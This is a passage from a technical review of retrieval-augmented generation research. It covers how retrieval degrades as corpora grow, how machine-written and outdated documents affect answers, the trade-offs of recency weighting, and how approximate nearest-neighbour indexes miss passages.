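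As in BEIR, missing labels account for some of the decline, because a larger index contains more good passages that are unlabeled and so count as mistakes. Reimers and Gurevych therefore ran a second test in which the added documents were random strings of letters and spaces. BM25 never ranked such a string above the relevant passage. The best dense model ranked one above it for 2.1% of questions with 100,000 strings in the index and for 7.0% with 100 million. DPR did worse when each random string carried a real Wikipedia title, ranking one above the relevant passage for 12.1% of questions with 100 million strings.

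These rates are far above what the cap formula predicts, but they grow much more slowly than they would if p were the same for every question. With a single p, a loss rate of 2.1% at 100,000 strings would rise to nearly 100% at 100 million. Most questions evidently lie far from the region where the model places nonsense, and a minority lie close to it.

Longer embeddings are also necessary for a different reason. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that an embedding of a given length can return only a limited number of different top-k sets. Each set needs its own question embedding, and if the retriever is to separate right from wrong by a clear margin, those embeddings can't lie too close together. Only so many fit on a sphere. If every possible set of k documents out of n is to be retrievable with a score gap of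 2γ, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

d ≥ log(number of possible sets) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With a score gap of 0.2 and a million documents, this requires at least 52 dimensions for sets of 10 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. In practice the requirement is higher. Weller and colleagues let an optimiser place the embeddings freely, without any text to represent, and recorded the number of documents at which it could no longer make every pair retrievable. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated the limit at about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

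Few companies need every pair, and failing to retrieve a combination nobody asks for does no harm. The limit matters more for questions that join unrelated conditions, such as "Which policies mention both parental leave and company cars?" Weller and colleagues recommend rerankers or several embeddings per passage for such questions, and the theorem applies only to systems that use one embedding per passage.

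### Half a million company documents

*BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested corpus growth on documents closer to a company's own files, and scored the final answers as well as the retrieval. The test material comes from EnterpriseRAG-Bench, which has 500 questions and 511,959 synthetic wiki pages, chats, tickets, e-mails and other records from a fictional company.

The smallest corpus had 1,144 documents. These included every document that the benchmark lists as evidence for an answer, 326 "traps" that cover the right topic but give a wrong version, date or decision, and 99 documents that resemble answers to questions the corpus can't answer. Wang and colleagues then added the remaining documents in steps of about 25%. Since the evidence and the traps were present from the start, any loss had to come from the added background documents.

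The same language model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote all the answers. An answer scored zero if a judge model found that it contradicted the reference answer. Otherwise, its score was the percentage of required facts it contained. BM25 and dense retrieval each supplied five passages. In HippoRAG 2, a graph-based system, a language model first extracts people, things and their relations from every passage, and the retriever then follows the links. The file agent was a language model with no index. It could list folders, search for exact strings and open files, with up to 80 model calls per question.

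| System | 1,144 documents | 6,980 | 42,587 | 131,876 | 511,959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 61.2 | 55.2 | 50.5 |
| Dense retrieval | 58.1 | 51.0 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 29.9 |
| File agent | 77.4 | 69.9 | 58.9 | 50.9 | 30.7 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 66.2 | 58.6 | 50.5 | 41.0 | – |

BM25 lost about a third of its score, and dense retrieval lost almost half. The file agent started slightly ahead of BM25 and ended 20 points behind, while using at least 39 times as many tokens per question. None of the four graph-based systems was built on the full corpus, because that required too many resources. Wang and colleagues estimate that building one of them, LightRAG, on the full corpus would take a single machine about four years.

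The agent collapsed because it often failed to find the right documents. On a sample of 150 questions at full size, it found at least one correct document for only 39%, compared with 72% for BM25. When it did find one, its answers scored 85.9, compared with 73.8 for BM25 on the questions where BM25 found one. Giving the same agent a BM25 search tool in place of the raw files raised its score on this sample from 36.9 to 69.4, compared with 54.8 for BM25 without an agent. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) reports a similar contrast. As the corpus grew eightfold, an agent that searched through an index kept an accuracy of 70–74%, whereas one that searched raw text became less accurate and its costs rose.

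The comparison between BM25 and dense retrieval is less general than the paper's title suggests. The embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, is small, and larger ones might lose less. The questions contain many exact names, which favours word matching, and the traps resemble the right documents in meaning, which hurts dense retrieval. When Wang and colleagues reworded the questions, BM25 still led dense retrieval by 63.9 to 51.8, but they ran this check only on the two smallest corpora. They also ran each system only once per question. The evidence that each system declines is stronger than the evidence for how the systems rank, since the decline appears in all of them and at nearly every step.

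### A graph experiment with a doubtful starting point

In *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report an even steeper decline. They asked questions about old novels and enlarged the corpus from about 56,000 tokens, roughly one book, to 1.13 million. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, the accuracy of standard RAG fell from 58.64% to 43.20%, while the graph-based HippoRAG 2 stayed between 53% and 57%. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the graph filters out similar but irrelevant passages, which accumulate as the corpus grows.

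However, the starting figure for standard RAG is probably a mistake. Its four small-corpus scores (64.73, 58.64, 65.75 and 60.61) are identical to its scores on a different dataset, of medical guidelines, in the paper's main results. On the novels, the main results give standard RAG 42.93% for complex reasoning. HippoRAG 2's small-corpus scores do match its main results on the novels. If the correct starting point for standard RAG is 42.93%, its accuracy on complex reasoning did not fall as the corpus grew, and its accuracy on simple fact retrieval fell by only about three points. The experiment would still show that the graph system was better at complex reasoning, but not that it lost less accuracy as the corpus grew.

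*M-RAG* (2026) provides cleaner evidence that standard dense retrieval gets worse on stories when there are more documents to search. On NarrativeQA, the baseline's F1, which measures an answer's word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 0.131 with only the right document to 0.072 with the full corpus. F1 for the paper's own method fell from 0.151 to 0.134. All four scores are low, so the baseline may not represent a well-tuned system.

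### When a larger corpus gives better answers

Most of these experiments placed the right passage in the corpus from the start, so additional documents had little to offer except competition. In practice, people usually add documents because something is missing. The effect on a set of questions depends on two factors:

P(right passage retrieved) = P(corpus contains one) × P(it reaches the top k, if it does)

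Adding documents raises the share of questions the corpus covers but tends to lower the share of those for which the retriever finds the right passage. Suppose the handbook covers 60% of the questions staff ask, and the retriever finds the right passage for 90% of those, or 54% of all questions. After the purchase, the corpus covers 90% of questions, but the retriever finds the right passage for only 70% of those. The overall rate rises to 63%, so the company would record an improvement, even though success on questions the old handbook already covered has dropped from 90% to 70%.

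Searching more of the open web has generally improved answers. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) divided 264 million web pages into 12 parts of 22 million and added them to the search index one at a time. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of general-knowledge questions. On Natural Questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's F1 rose from 40.3 with one part to 47.9 with all twelve. With two parts it reached 44.2, higher than the 8-billion-parameter model's 42.4 with one.

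Performance improved because, as the corpus grew, the eight passages given to the generator were more likely to contain the correct answer. The models' success at using such passages barely changed. Most of the benefit came early, and gains beyond about five times the original corpus size were too small to distinguish from chance. Ning and colleagues warn against applying the result to company documents, because the web corpus may overlap with the models' training data.

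*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) also found steady improvement as the datastore grew on Natural Questions, the similar TriviaQA and MMLU, a broad exam. On medical exam questions, only a weaker model clearly benefited. The choice of documents can matter more than their number. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) built a collection from several sources and heavily filtered web pages, and retrieving from it improved results by 8.1% on average. This collection beat the trillion-token one on MMLU with 4% of the memory. Wikipedia alone brought little benefit on average and made results worse on many of the tests.

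Better coverage is likely to outweigh added competition when many questions have no answer in the existing corpus, or when new documents repeat the answer in other words, giving the retriever more chances to find it. Both conditions are common on the web, where thousands of pages may name the maker of a soft drink. Competition is likely to matter more when a single passage holds the answer and the new documents cover similar subjects. A company that buys another firm and adds its documents faces this problem with nearly every policy it already has. It can check whether retrieval has worsened by keeping a set of questions that the old corpus answered and scoring them separately after each large addition.

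### When the new documents are machine-written

Machine-written text can increase both the number of documents competing with the correct one and how high they score. For a question about parental leave, an invoice has almost no chance of outscoring the parental-leave page, but an article that a language model wrote to answer the question, using the same sources, may have a chance closer to one in two.

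Several earlier studies reported that dense retrievers prefer machine-written text even when the meaning is the same. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, traced much of this preference to training. They mixed human-written passages with versions rewritten by the language model Llama 2 and checked which version the retrievers ranked first. On scientific claims, Contriever initially ranked a relevant human version first for 27.7% of the questions and a machine version first for 22.7%. After it was trained on MS MARCO, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. The order also reversed on Natural Questions. Models without such training had no consistent preference.

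A popular explanation for the bias toward machine-written documents is that retrievers score predictable text higher, and language models tend to produce such text. Xion and Nejdl tested this with a measure of predictability taken from the retrievers themselves and found that it agreed with relevance little better than chance. Their tests cover only two datasets and fairly old models, so the size of the bias in current retrievers is unknown.

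Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, examined what happens when such text accumulates. For each of 1,000 MS MARCO questions, they collected ten pages from Google. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write 20 articles per question from random combinations of those pages, with instructions to optimise them for search engines. They added one article at a time and recorded the top ten results and the final answers. With BM25 as the retriever, the results were:

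| Machine-written share of the pool | Share of the top ten | Share of citations | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% |
| 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
| 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |

The outcome was similar when a language model did the ranking. By the end, 80% of the top ten results were machine-written, and accuracy was 70.2%. Yu, Kim and Kim call this "retrieval collapse". Someone who monitored only accuracy would not notice that nearly all the evidence now came from one model's summaries of the same ten pages.

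The machine-written articles were better evidence on average than the original pages, which helps explain why accuracy stayed stable but also makes that stability less reassuring. The judge model rated 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the original pages, yet the answers hardly improved. GPT-5-nano wrote another, worse set of articles without the original pages and then replaced some facts with plausible errors. These made up 67% of the pool but only 19% of BM25's top ten and almost none of the language model's. Being machine-written was evidently not enough to rank highly. The successful articles used material from pages that already ranked well, along with those pages' distinctive keywords.

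Each question in this experiment had a pool of at most 30 documents, so the top ten covered at least a third of it. By the end, 67% of the top ten would have been machine-written by chance, and the actual share was about 14 percentage points higher. On the real web, an article competes with millions of pages to reach such a shortlist. Models from a single family also wrote the articles, produced the answers and judged them.

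### When a model retrieves its own answers

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) studied a tighter loop, in which somebody publishes a model's answer and the model later retrieves it. They began with the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for 1,019 questions, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" In each round, a model answered the question ten times from the available pages. The same model then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, which became sources for the next round.

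In one version of the simulation, new articles replaced all the existing sources every round, and in another they replaced one source at a time. The most realistic version added one article per round to a searchable pool that still contained the originals. Druck and Smith counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same people or products. For questions whose answers didn't list people or products, they required the answers in every sampled pair to be paraphrases of each other.

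Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. In the largest test of the searchable pool, which used 742 questions and GPT-5.2, the share of collapsed questions rose from 7% to 74%. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed on most questions when the simulation replaced one source at a time. Without articles the models had written themselves, the answers kept their normal variety.

A single machine-written article could be enough to cause collapse. Among the comparison questions where Druck and Smith replaced one source at a time, the share that had collapsed rose from 3% at the start to 23% after the first replacement. At that point the models cited their own articles 38.9% of the time, other machine-written pages 9.4% and human-written pages 7.4%. Quality explained part of the difference, since the new articles answered the question more directly. But among sources with top marks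 for directness, organisation and relevance, the models still cited their own articles 38.2% of the time and the originals 13.3%.

*On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) found that machine-written text made no difference to accuracy once versions of a document preserved the answer equally well. That paper compared rewritings of the same document, while the articles in *RAG Collapse* repeated an answer the model had already chosen, so the results may not conflict. Druck and Smith also found that machine authorship had no effect on citations after they controlled for quality. The effect seems to depend on the article containing the model's own answer, or perhaps its own style, which their experiment can't separate from the content.

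Collapse here means that the answers became more alike. The study did not measure whether they became less accurate, and Druck and Smith excluded questions with one correct answer, where agreement is desirable. But agreement clearly stopped being informative. When they repeated the Twitch question nine times from the start, each run settled on a completely consistent list of streamers, but the lists differed between runs.

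The simulations probably exaggerate the speed of the process. They added no new human-written pages, and each article they added expanded the model's answer to the exact question being tested. Druck and Smith, who work at the marketing firm Graphite, also don't show that collapse is already happening in public systems, but ChatGPT does already cite machine-written pages. A detector classified 42.7% of the pages it cited for their questions in June 2026 as wholly or partly machine-written, up from 38.9% in January. Such detectors make mistakes, and they can't tell whether a model based a page on its own answers.

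A company can create the same loop without publishing anything. Suppose staff paste the assistant's answer, "You get 12 weeks of parental leave", into their team pages, and the retriever indexes those pages too. The copies use the wording of the question, so five of them may outrank the handbook page they came from. The generator then receives five passages with the same answer, all from one source. If the rule changes to 16 weeks, correcting the handbook will not be enough, because the copies will still fill the top five.

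## Documents that were right and no longer are

A document can become wrong without anybody editing it. If the company's 16-week rule takes effect on 1 April 2026, the handbook page that lists 12 weeks has the right answer to "How many weeks of parental leave do I get?" through 31 March and the wrong one after that.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, describe this with a period I, during which a document gives the correct answer to a question:

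g(t) = 1 if the date t lies within I, and 0 otherwise

This property, temporal validity, depends on the question as well as the document. The 12-week page remains a good source for "How much parental leave did we offer in 2025?" Unlike the falsehoods that researchers sometimes insert into a corpus to test a system, an outdated document is genuine and often official, so checking who wrote it does not reveal the problem.

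### Why similarity scores miss the change

The old page's similarity score stays the same after 1 April because neither the page nor the question has changed. The new page has no particular advantage, because it differs from the old one only in the number of weeks, and the question contains no number.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 widely used embedding models on synthetic financial text. The models generally did poorly at capturing numerical details, such as the difference between growth of 2% and growth of 20%. A model that handled numbers better would place the two leave pages further apart, but that alone would not place the 16-week page closer to the question.

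*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) compared updates with repetitions. An update changes a value, as when a service moves from port 8000 to port 8080, while a repetition states the same fact in different words. On average, the updates were more similar to the original than the repetitions were, because changing a number alters less of the text than rephrasing the sentence. A similarity threshold therefore can't separate the two. A company that deletes near-duplicates from its index could delete the new leave rule as a copy of the old one.

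Often, only a later document records that a rule has ended. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives the example of a construction contract in which a reader needs to find the grade of concrete for a station box. To reach the right answer, Grade 40, the reader has to follow a chain of deletions and replacements through documents from 2020, 2022 and 2024. All three match the question well, and the 2020 document contains no sign of the later changes.

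### Better retrievers also find more outdated passages

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often retrieval returns outdated text. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and had language models turn the factual changes into questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. Their BM25 search engine held both the old and new versions of the articles. The table shows how often the top five results for a question included current or outdated evidence. The first two rows are for whole documents and the others are for passages.

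| Method | Current evidence in top 5 | Outdated evidence in top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, no time weighting | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Search engine, older documents marked down | 70.2% | 49.5% |
| BGE-Base embeddings | 70.2% | 52.9% |
| BGE-M3 embeddings | 73.1% | 55.1% |
| BGE-M3 with reranker | 77.5% | 56.8% |

Without time weighting, the search engine found outdated documents slightly more often than current ones. Lowering the scores of older documents nearly halved the share of outdated results, but it also removed current documents for 17% of the questions. The embedding model BGE-M3 found more of both current and outdated passages than BGE-Base, and adding a reranker raised both figures again.

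The comparison covers only two embedding models and one reranker. The reranker raised BGE-M3's rate for current passages by 4.4 points, but its rate for outdated ones by 1.7 points. Ouyang and colleagues note that their outdated documents are mostly earlier versions of the same articles, so they resemble each other more than outdated pages on the web do. Successive editions of a handbook are much closer to this set-up than web pages are.

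The generator did not reliably correct the retriever's mistakes, although the prompt gave today's date and each document's last modification date and told the model to prefer recent information. When Llama-3.1-70B received one current passage and two irrelevant ones, it answered correctly 93.0% of the time, answered wrongly 4.3% of the time, and expressed uncertainty in the remaining cases. Adding one outdated passage lowered its share of correct answers to 80.8% and raised its share of wrong answers to 14.6%. With the same change, Qwen2.5-7B's share of correct answers fell from 77.2% to 53.7%.

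The order of the passages also mattered, but the best order differed between models. With the newest passage first, Llama-3.1-70B improved to 88.0% correct, while Qwen2.5-7B dropped to 40.8%. With the newest passage last, Qwen2.5-7B reached 61.7% and Llama-3.1-70B fell to 74.4%. These are 2024 models, so the percentages are dated, but the result suggests that copying a passage order from one model to another is risky.

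### When an outdated document replaces a correct answer

The HoH scores include questions that the model might have got wrong anyway. Ahmed and colleagues isolated the damage done by retrieval. They collected 317 "knowledge reversals", cases in which an official source had replaced an earlier answer: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one legal reversal, the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine in 2024 under which judges deferred to federal agencies.

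They first asked each model the question without any documents, then asked again with one outdated document. The poisoning rate is

P = (questions the model got right alone but not with the outdated document) / (questions the model got right alone)

Despite the name, nobody planted the documents to mislead. The rate counts unclear answers as failures along with outdated ones. On the medical questions, the researchers varied the label on the document and the instruction that followed it:

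| Label and instruction | Llama-3.1-8B (53 questions) | Qwen2.5-7B (51 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Year only, no instruction | 30% | 37% |
| "Most current", no instruction | 34% | 61% |
| Year only, told to follow the document | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current", told to follow the document | 66% | 76% |

The first row is the best evidence that models trust outdated text too readily. The last two rows partly measure how well the model follows instructions, because the prompt included an instruction to follow the document "if it conflicts with prior knowledge". Those rows are still relevant to real systems, whose builders often give similar instructions so that answers come from company documents rather than parametric memory. The same instructions can make a model repeat a document that is out of date.

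Six Qwen and Llama models gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions when given the same instruction and an up-to-date document. The models can use documents well, but they use valid and expired ones in much the same way.

Poisoning rates varied widely by subject. When four Qwen and Llama models were told to follow the document, the rates were 66–91% in medicine, 20–62% in law, 41–54% on platform policies and 17–35% in software. Larger models were not consistently safer. Llama-3.1-70B had a higher rate than the 8B version in medicine (91% against 66%) but a lower one in software (17% against 29%).

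GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, answered 92–100% of the questions correctly on its own, depending on the subject. After receiving one outdated document, it abandoned 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine, but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 on platform policies. The test appears to have used the instruction to follow the document, so it is weak evidence of what GPT-5.5 does without that instruction.

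Each document in these experiments contained only a year and a one-sentence recommendation, and came with no newer document to contradict it. A real retriever would often return the new version as well, which could make the errors less frequent.

In a private corpus, the danger may be greater than the poisoning rate suggests. A generator that wasn't trained on the company's handbook has no correct answer about the 16-week rule to lose, so the rate would exclude a question about it. But the generator also has nothing in parametric memory that conflicts with the old page.

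### A date is not an expiry date

Ahmed and colleagues then kept the document and the question the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. They used 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the earlier recommendation ended. For each one, the model chose between the old and the new answer twice, once for a date when the document was still valid and once for a date after it had expired. They measured the difference:

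G = (share of old answers while valid) − (share of old answers after expiry)

G is 1 for a model that always switches at the right time and 0 for a model that ignores the date. In two other versions of the test, the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry in a sentence | Expiry in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
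| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, the two large models made the required switch in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. When the prompt stated the expiry in a sentence, they switched in 50 and 47. The small models improved much less.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models can apply a clear rule about validity but don't reliably infer one from dates. Part of the difficulty is that a publication date doesn't show when a document stops being valid. A leave policy published in January 2024 may still apply in May 2026, since many policies last for years. To tell whether it has changed, a model needs either knowledge of the change or a statement such as "This rule applied until 31 March 2026". With that statement, it only has to compare two dates.

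Experiments on the models' internal activity support this explanation. For each question, Ahmed and colleagues took two prompts, one with a valid date and one with an expired date, and swapped the models' internal state at the position of that date. This transferred almost all the preference for one answer over the other, while the same swap at the document's publication date had almost no effect. Some of the components involved also contributed to ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. For each model, the researchers selected up to 20 questions on which it already switched answers correctly, so the experiment explains how the models succeed rather than why they usually fail.

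Asking a model whether a document is outdated is not a reliable substitute for an expiry date. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it still failed on 35 of 53 questions it could answer correctly without the document.

### When a corpus changes and the answers survive

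A corpus can change a lot without its answers becoming wrong. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. They searched ten collections of code and documentation as they stood in October 2024 and again in October 2025. Over that year, LangChain's own collection shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628.

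The 2025 corpus still supported every key fact in the answers to 202 of the 203 questions. LangChain's share of the supporting documents fell from 51% to 25%, but related projects such as LlamaIndex now covered much of the same material. A retriever that matched content could find the information in its new location, but one that looked for particular files would have failed on some questions.

The ranking of 14 retrievers also remained stable. Kuissi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For recall@50, τ was 0.978, which means that only one of the 91 pairs changed order. It was lower for two other measures, at 0.846 and 0.692. Most retrievers scored slightly lower in 2025 on the measure that weights the top ten results. BM25 fell from 0.228 to 0.187, and the Qwen3 embedding model with 8 billion parameters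 from 0.503 to 0.480.

This is good evidence that information can survive a major reorganisation, but weaker evidence that the answers were still correct. The test took its key facts from the original Stack Overflow answers and checked whether documents from 2025 supported them. If the best answer to a question had changed, a passage supporting the old answer would still have counted as a success. Kuissi and colleagues point out that for a source like Wikipedia, where the answers themselves change, researchers may need to write new key facts for each date.

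The developers had also removed many old files from their collections, so the 2025 corpus contained far fewer outdated versions than an archive would. Companies that keep every edition of a policy in the same index will probably get worse results.

### Which systems lose quality over time

LongEval, a research competition, tests search systems on questions and documents from successive periods. It judges relevance by what users clicked. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) reports results for web pages from the French search engine Qwant and for scientific papers. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (Wu and Yang, 2026) gives scores from the next year's competition, which followed scientific papers for longer. The scores below are nDCG@10.

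| Test and system | First period | Last period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Web, March to August 2023** | | | |
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.254 | −10% |
| Boost for pages users clicked earlier | 0.529 | 0.374 | −29% |
| Query expansion, reranking and earlier clicks | 0.546 | 0.368 | −33% |
| **Science, late 2024 to January 2025** | | | |
| BM25 on full text | 0.102 | 0.292 | +186% |
| **Science, spring to autumn 2025** | | | |
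| BM25 on titles and abstracts | 0.270 | 0.140 | −48% |
| Qwen3 dense retrieval | 0.228 | 0.125 | −45% |
| BM25 on full text with time features | 0.285 | 0.180 | −37% |

Ageing can't explain all of these changes. The scientific BM25 system's score almost tripled in about two months, and the later test mostly used different questions, which were evidently easier for it. BM25 is a useful reference because it has no trained model that could become out of date. If BM25 and another system fall by the same amount, the later test was probably just harder. Any further fall in the other system probably comes from that system itself.

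By this standard, the web systems that relied on earlier clicks aged the most. A page that users preferred in February may no longer be the best result in August. Past clicks were still useful, since both systems in the table finished well ahead of BM25. On scientific papers in 2025, dense retrieval lost about as much as BM25, so the scores don't show that the embedding model had aged. The ranking of the web systems barely changed between March and August 2023 (Kendall's τ of 0.893), but the ranking in the first scientific test changed more (τ of 0.500).

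A stable ranking of retrievers helps a company choose one, but it doesn't show that the chosen retriever will return valid documents. LongEval measures whether a system finds the pages users clicked, and people may click on an outdated page because it looks like the right answer.

### The cost of preferring newer documents

The obvious remedy is to rank newer documents higher. Ahmed and colleagues tested a reranker that takes the four passages most similar to the question and scores each one as

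score = 0.5 × cosine similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. The last term adds 0.1 if the text contains explicit language about one rule replacing another. If the old leave page has a cosine of 0.82 and a recency of 0, it scores 0.41. The new page, with a cosine of 0.81 and a recency of 1, scores 0.905.

Almost any recent passage would outrank older ones. A new memo about leave forms with a cosine similarity of only 0.50 scores 0.75, which beats a page from the oldest year even if that page is still valid and matches the question perfectly. Reranking only the four most similar passages reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

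In the test, the index held one current and two outdated documents for each question. With correct dates, the reranker lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on law and medicine, but the rates were still 53–61%. These rates appear to cover all the questions, rather than only those the model could answer alone. Without dates, the reranker's effect ranged from lowering poisoning by 4.0 points to raising it by 1.1. With incorrect dates, it never chose the current document. This matters for company files, where a date often records when somebody last saved or copied a document, not when its rules took effect.

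Preferring recent documents can also replace one kind of error with another. In *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu (2026) generated successive versions of company policies, such as parental leave, and some recent but false rumours from chat messages. A word-matching retriever put an outdated version first for 35% of the questions about current rules. Adding a time score reduced this to 6.7%, but the share of correct results rose only from 50% to 60%, so other errors, such as rumours and recent documents on the wrong topic, must have increased from about 15% to 33%.

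Part of the reason may be how quickly Xu's time score falls. A document outside its period of validity gets 0.05, while a valid one starts at 1 and loses half its score every 30 days. After about 130 days, a rule that still applies scores no higher than an expired one. A leave policy can easily remain in force longer than that.

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support*, counted the errors on both sides of this trade-off. Their system answers customer-support tickets by retrieving earlier decisions. They simulated 2,000 tickets over four quarters. From the second quarter on, some tickets repeated an earlier question whose correct answer had since changed. They compared ordinary retrieval with a version that multiplied each decision's similarity score by 0.99861 for every decision added after it, which halves the score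 after about 500 decisions, or one quarter.

| Changed tickets per quarter | Changed tickets in total | Unchanged tickets | Errors avoided on changed tickets | Errors added on unchanged tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 1,850 | 12–13 | 43–49 |
| 40% | 600 | 1,400 | 16–23 | 18–26 |

When few answers changed, marking down old decisions added more than three errors for each one it avoided. When many changed, it nearly broke even. In general, it reduces the total number of errors only if

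f × b > (1 − f) × c

where f is the share of cases whose answer has changed, b is the reduction in the error rate on those cases, and c is the increase on all the others. The inequality treats all errors as equally serious. At the lower rate of change, relying on an outdated decision would have to cost almost four times as much as an ordinary mistake to justify the method. That could be true of a medical guideline, but probably not of most support tickets. The tickets and the staff in this study were simulated, so its numbers should not be used to set the weighting in a real system.

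Some questions can only be answered correctly from an old document. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of a developer who asks about the stability of a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. The function was experimental in that version, but the documentation for version 16.20.2 marks it as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop using it. A retriever that always favoured the newest page would return the wrong status.

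Wu and Yang therefore gave recency more weight for questions on current topics and less for questions on foundational ones. Their full-text system with time features was the best of their entries in the official competition, but in their own development tests a similar adjustment reduced the nDCG@10 of full-text BM25 from 0.330 to 0.009. They attribute the failure to poor calibration. Recency was also unlikely to help in this test, because all the relevant documents with dates came from before March 2025 and many competing documents were newer.

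Recording when each rule starts and ends avoids much of this trade-off. The system can exclude the 12-week page when answering questions about current leave, however closely the page matches the question, and still use it for questions about 2025. In Xu's tests, a time score that used the date in the question raised accuracy on questions about past rules from 1.7% to 71.7%. But somebody has to enter the old rule's end date when the company approves the new one, and every copy needs the same date, including copies staff have pasted into team pages.

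## When the index or the embedding model no longer matches the queries

A retriever can miss a passage even when the passage is still current and its embedding is the closest to the question's. Large systems rarely compare the question with every stored embedding, because that takes too long. They use an index to compare it with only a small share of them, which may not include the right passage.

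To a user, this fault looks the same as an embedding error, where the embedding model places a wrong passage closest to the question. An operator can tell them apart with an exact search, which compares the question with every passage. If the exact search returns the right passage in its top k but the index doesn't, the index is at fault. If neither returns it, the embedding is at fault, and a better index won't help.

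Researchers grade an index by its search recall, the share of the true k nearest neighbours that it returns. The embeddings determine which neighbours count as true, so an index with a search recall of 1 still returns the wrong passages if the embedding model ranks them first.

Small companies can avoid index errors by comparing each question with every passage. For a handbook of 5,000 passages, each represented by 768 numbers, this takes about four million multiplications, which a laptop can do in milliseconds. Approximate search becomes useful when the corpus is much larger.

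### How graph and cluster indexes search

A graph index, such as the widely used HNSW, links each stored embedding to a few dozen others, mostly close ones. Hua, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, set out the usual search:

1. Start at an entry point and put it on a list of the best candidates so far.
2. Take the closest candidate not yet explored and measure how far each of its linked neighbours lies from the question.
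3. Add these neighbours to the list, but keep only the L closest, where L might be 100.
4. Repeat until no unexplored candidate could improve the list, then return the k closest.

The search can only find passages linked from a passage it has already explored. A larger L makes the search explore more widely but take longer.

A cluster index groups nearby embeddings into clusters and records the centre of each one. The search compares the question with the centres, opens the few closest clusters and checks the passages inside them. In one set-up, *Towards Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divided the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages into 4,000 clusters and opened between 10 and 200 of them per question. Opening 40 clusters means checking about 1% of the passages.

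A passage near the edge of a cluster is easy to miss. Suppose two cluster centres lie on a line at 0 and 10. A passage at 5.2 belongs to the second cluster, while a question at 4.8 is closer to the first centre. If the search opens only the cluster with the nearest centre, it misses the passage, even though the passage is just 0.4 away from the question.

### Why unusual questions are harder to search for

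Cluster and graph indexes normally take their structure from the stored embeddings alone. *OOD-DiskANN* (Jaiswal, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2022) gave an early account of what goes wrong when questions come from a different region of the embedding space. The nearest neighbours of such a question tend to lie far from it and from each other. In a cluster index, they are scattered over clusters whose centres may not be the closest to the question. In a graph index, they have few links to each other, so a search that finds one may stop before it reaches the rest.

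The theory behind graph indexes has the same limitation. Hua and colleagues note that the designs these indexes approximate generally guarantee success only when the query's embedding is identical or close to a stored one. In their tests, most searches did reach the right area but found only some of the neighbours there.

Many indexes also compress embeddings to save memory, which adds another error. Compression replaces a passage's embedding x with a stand-in μ from a limited set. For a question q, Jaiswal and colleagues write the error in squared distance as

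‖q − x‖² − ‖q − μ‖² = 2 × ‖(x + μ)/2 − q‖ × ‖x − μ‖ × cos θ

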